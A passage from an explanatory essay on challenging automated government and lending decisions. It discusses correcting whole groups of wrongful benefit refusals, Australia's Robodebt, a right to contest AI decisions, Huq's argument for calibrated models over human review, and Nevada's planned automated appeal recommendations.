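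The most effective remedy is often to correct the decisions of everyone affected by the same fault. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong refusals happened because the software counted trust money. If those people appeal and win at the same rate as everyone else, 120 get their money and 1,880 do not. Once Owen wins, the ministry could search its records for the other refusals that counted trust money and reopen them without waiting for appeals. Correcting them all would reduce the errors left after appeals from 4,700 to 2,820.

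Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without such a duty. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the agency did not challenge them at a higher level, where a decision would have been public and more influential, and it went on averaging other people's incomes until late 2019.

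Correcting decisions for a whole group is harder when the fault is in a prediction or a judgement. A ministry can list everyone with a trust account, but an exam board would have to find every script that a marking model might have marked wrongly, and university places may already be full. A bank that finds its model scores people with irregular incomes too low can score past applicants again, but some will no longer want the loan.

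Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States needs an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to checks on whole systems. The two support each other because an audit can find a pattern that no claimant could see, and a single claimant with a document such as a trust deed can reveal a fault that the auditors did not think to test for. A right to contest will help other people more if a successful challenge obliges the institution to look for similar cases.

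### The case against a right to a human decision

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reports that the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and finds each of them inadequate. On this view, people should have a right to better decisions, whether from humans or machines. Humans can also be inaccurate, biased and unable to explain themselves, so a right to a human decision may leave a claimant with a worse decision than the one she already has.

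For predictions, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A model is calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For instance, if it gives a set of borrowers an 8 per cent risk of default, about 8 in 100 of them should default. An auditor can check whether this holds for different groups. Courts could enforce such a right, and a successful case could improve the model for everyone, including people who would never appeal.

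This is a strong argument for testing models but a weaker one for dropping individual review. A calibrated model can still refuse the plumber, even though he may be one of the 92 in 100 who would repay. It can also rely on a record that wrongly shows a missed payment. Calibration doesn't help Owen either, because his case depends on what the regulations mean and who owns the £12,000. His complaint needs a reviewer, human or automated, that can get those facts and the law right.

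Individual review also takes a lot of staff time. If each of the 1,450 appeals in the example takes four hours, the office spends 5,800 hours to correct 300 refusals, or about 19 hours for each. The same staff could instead investigate faults that affect thousands of people. Reviews of weak cases also delay the strong ones, and a claimant who wins after eight months may already have lost her home. These are good reasons to find errors earlier, but they do not show that a claimant should bear an error because correcting it takes so much time.

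Automation might eventually speed up appeals. Nevada planned a system that would read the transcript and documents from an unemployment benefit hearing and recommend whether to approve, deny or change the claim. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) describes the aim as cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee would review each recommendation and either sign or revise it.

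Faster rulings would help people waiting for money. But five minutes is not long to check a three-hour task, and the referee would see the software's reasoning before forming her own view, then sign reasons she did not write. If the claimant had appealed against an automated refusal, the only stage where they could expect independent judgement might also depend on software.

An automated appeal could be better than none. Few wrongly refused people would object to a program that read Owen's deed, recognised the exemption and paid him the same day. The Regulatory Review suggests that people may eventually demand AI decisions from government. A sensible first step would be to let software grant appeals but not reject them, and to let anyone dissatisfied with the result go to a tribunal. The tribunal would need the power to decide that the ministry had misread the law, because a program that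 follows the ministry's instructions will repeat that mistake each time Owen appeals.
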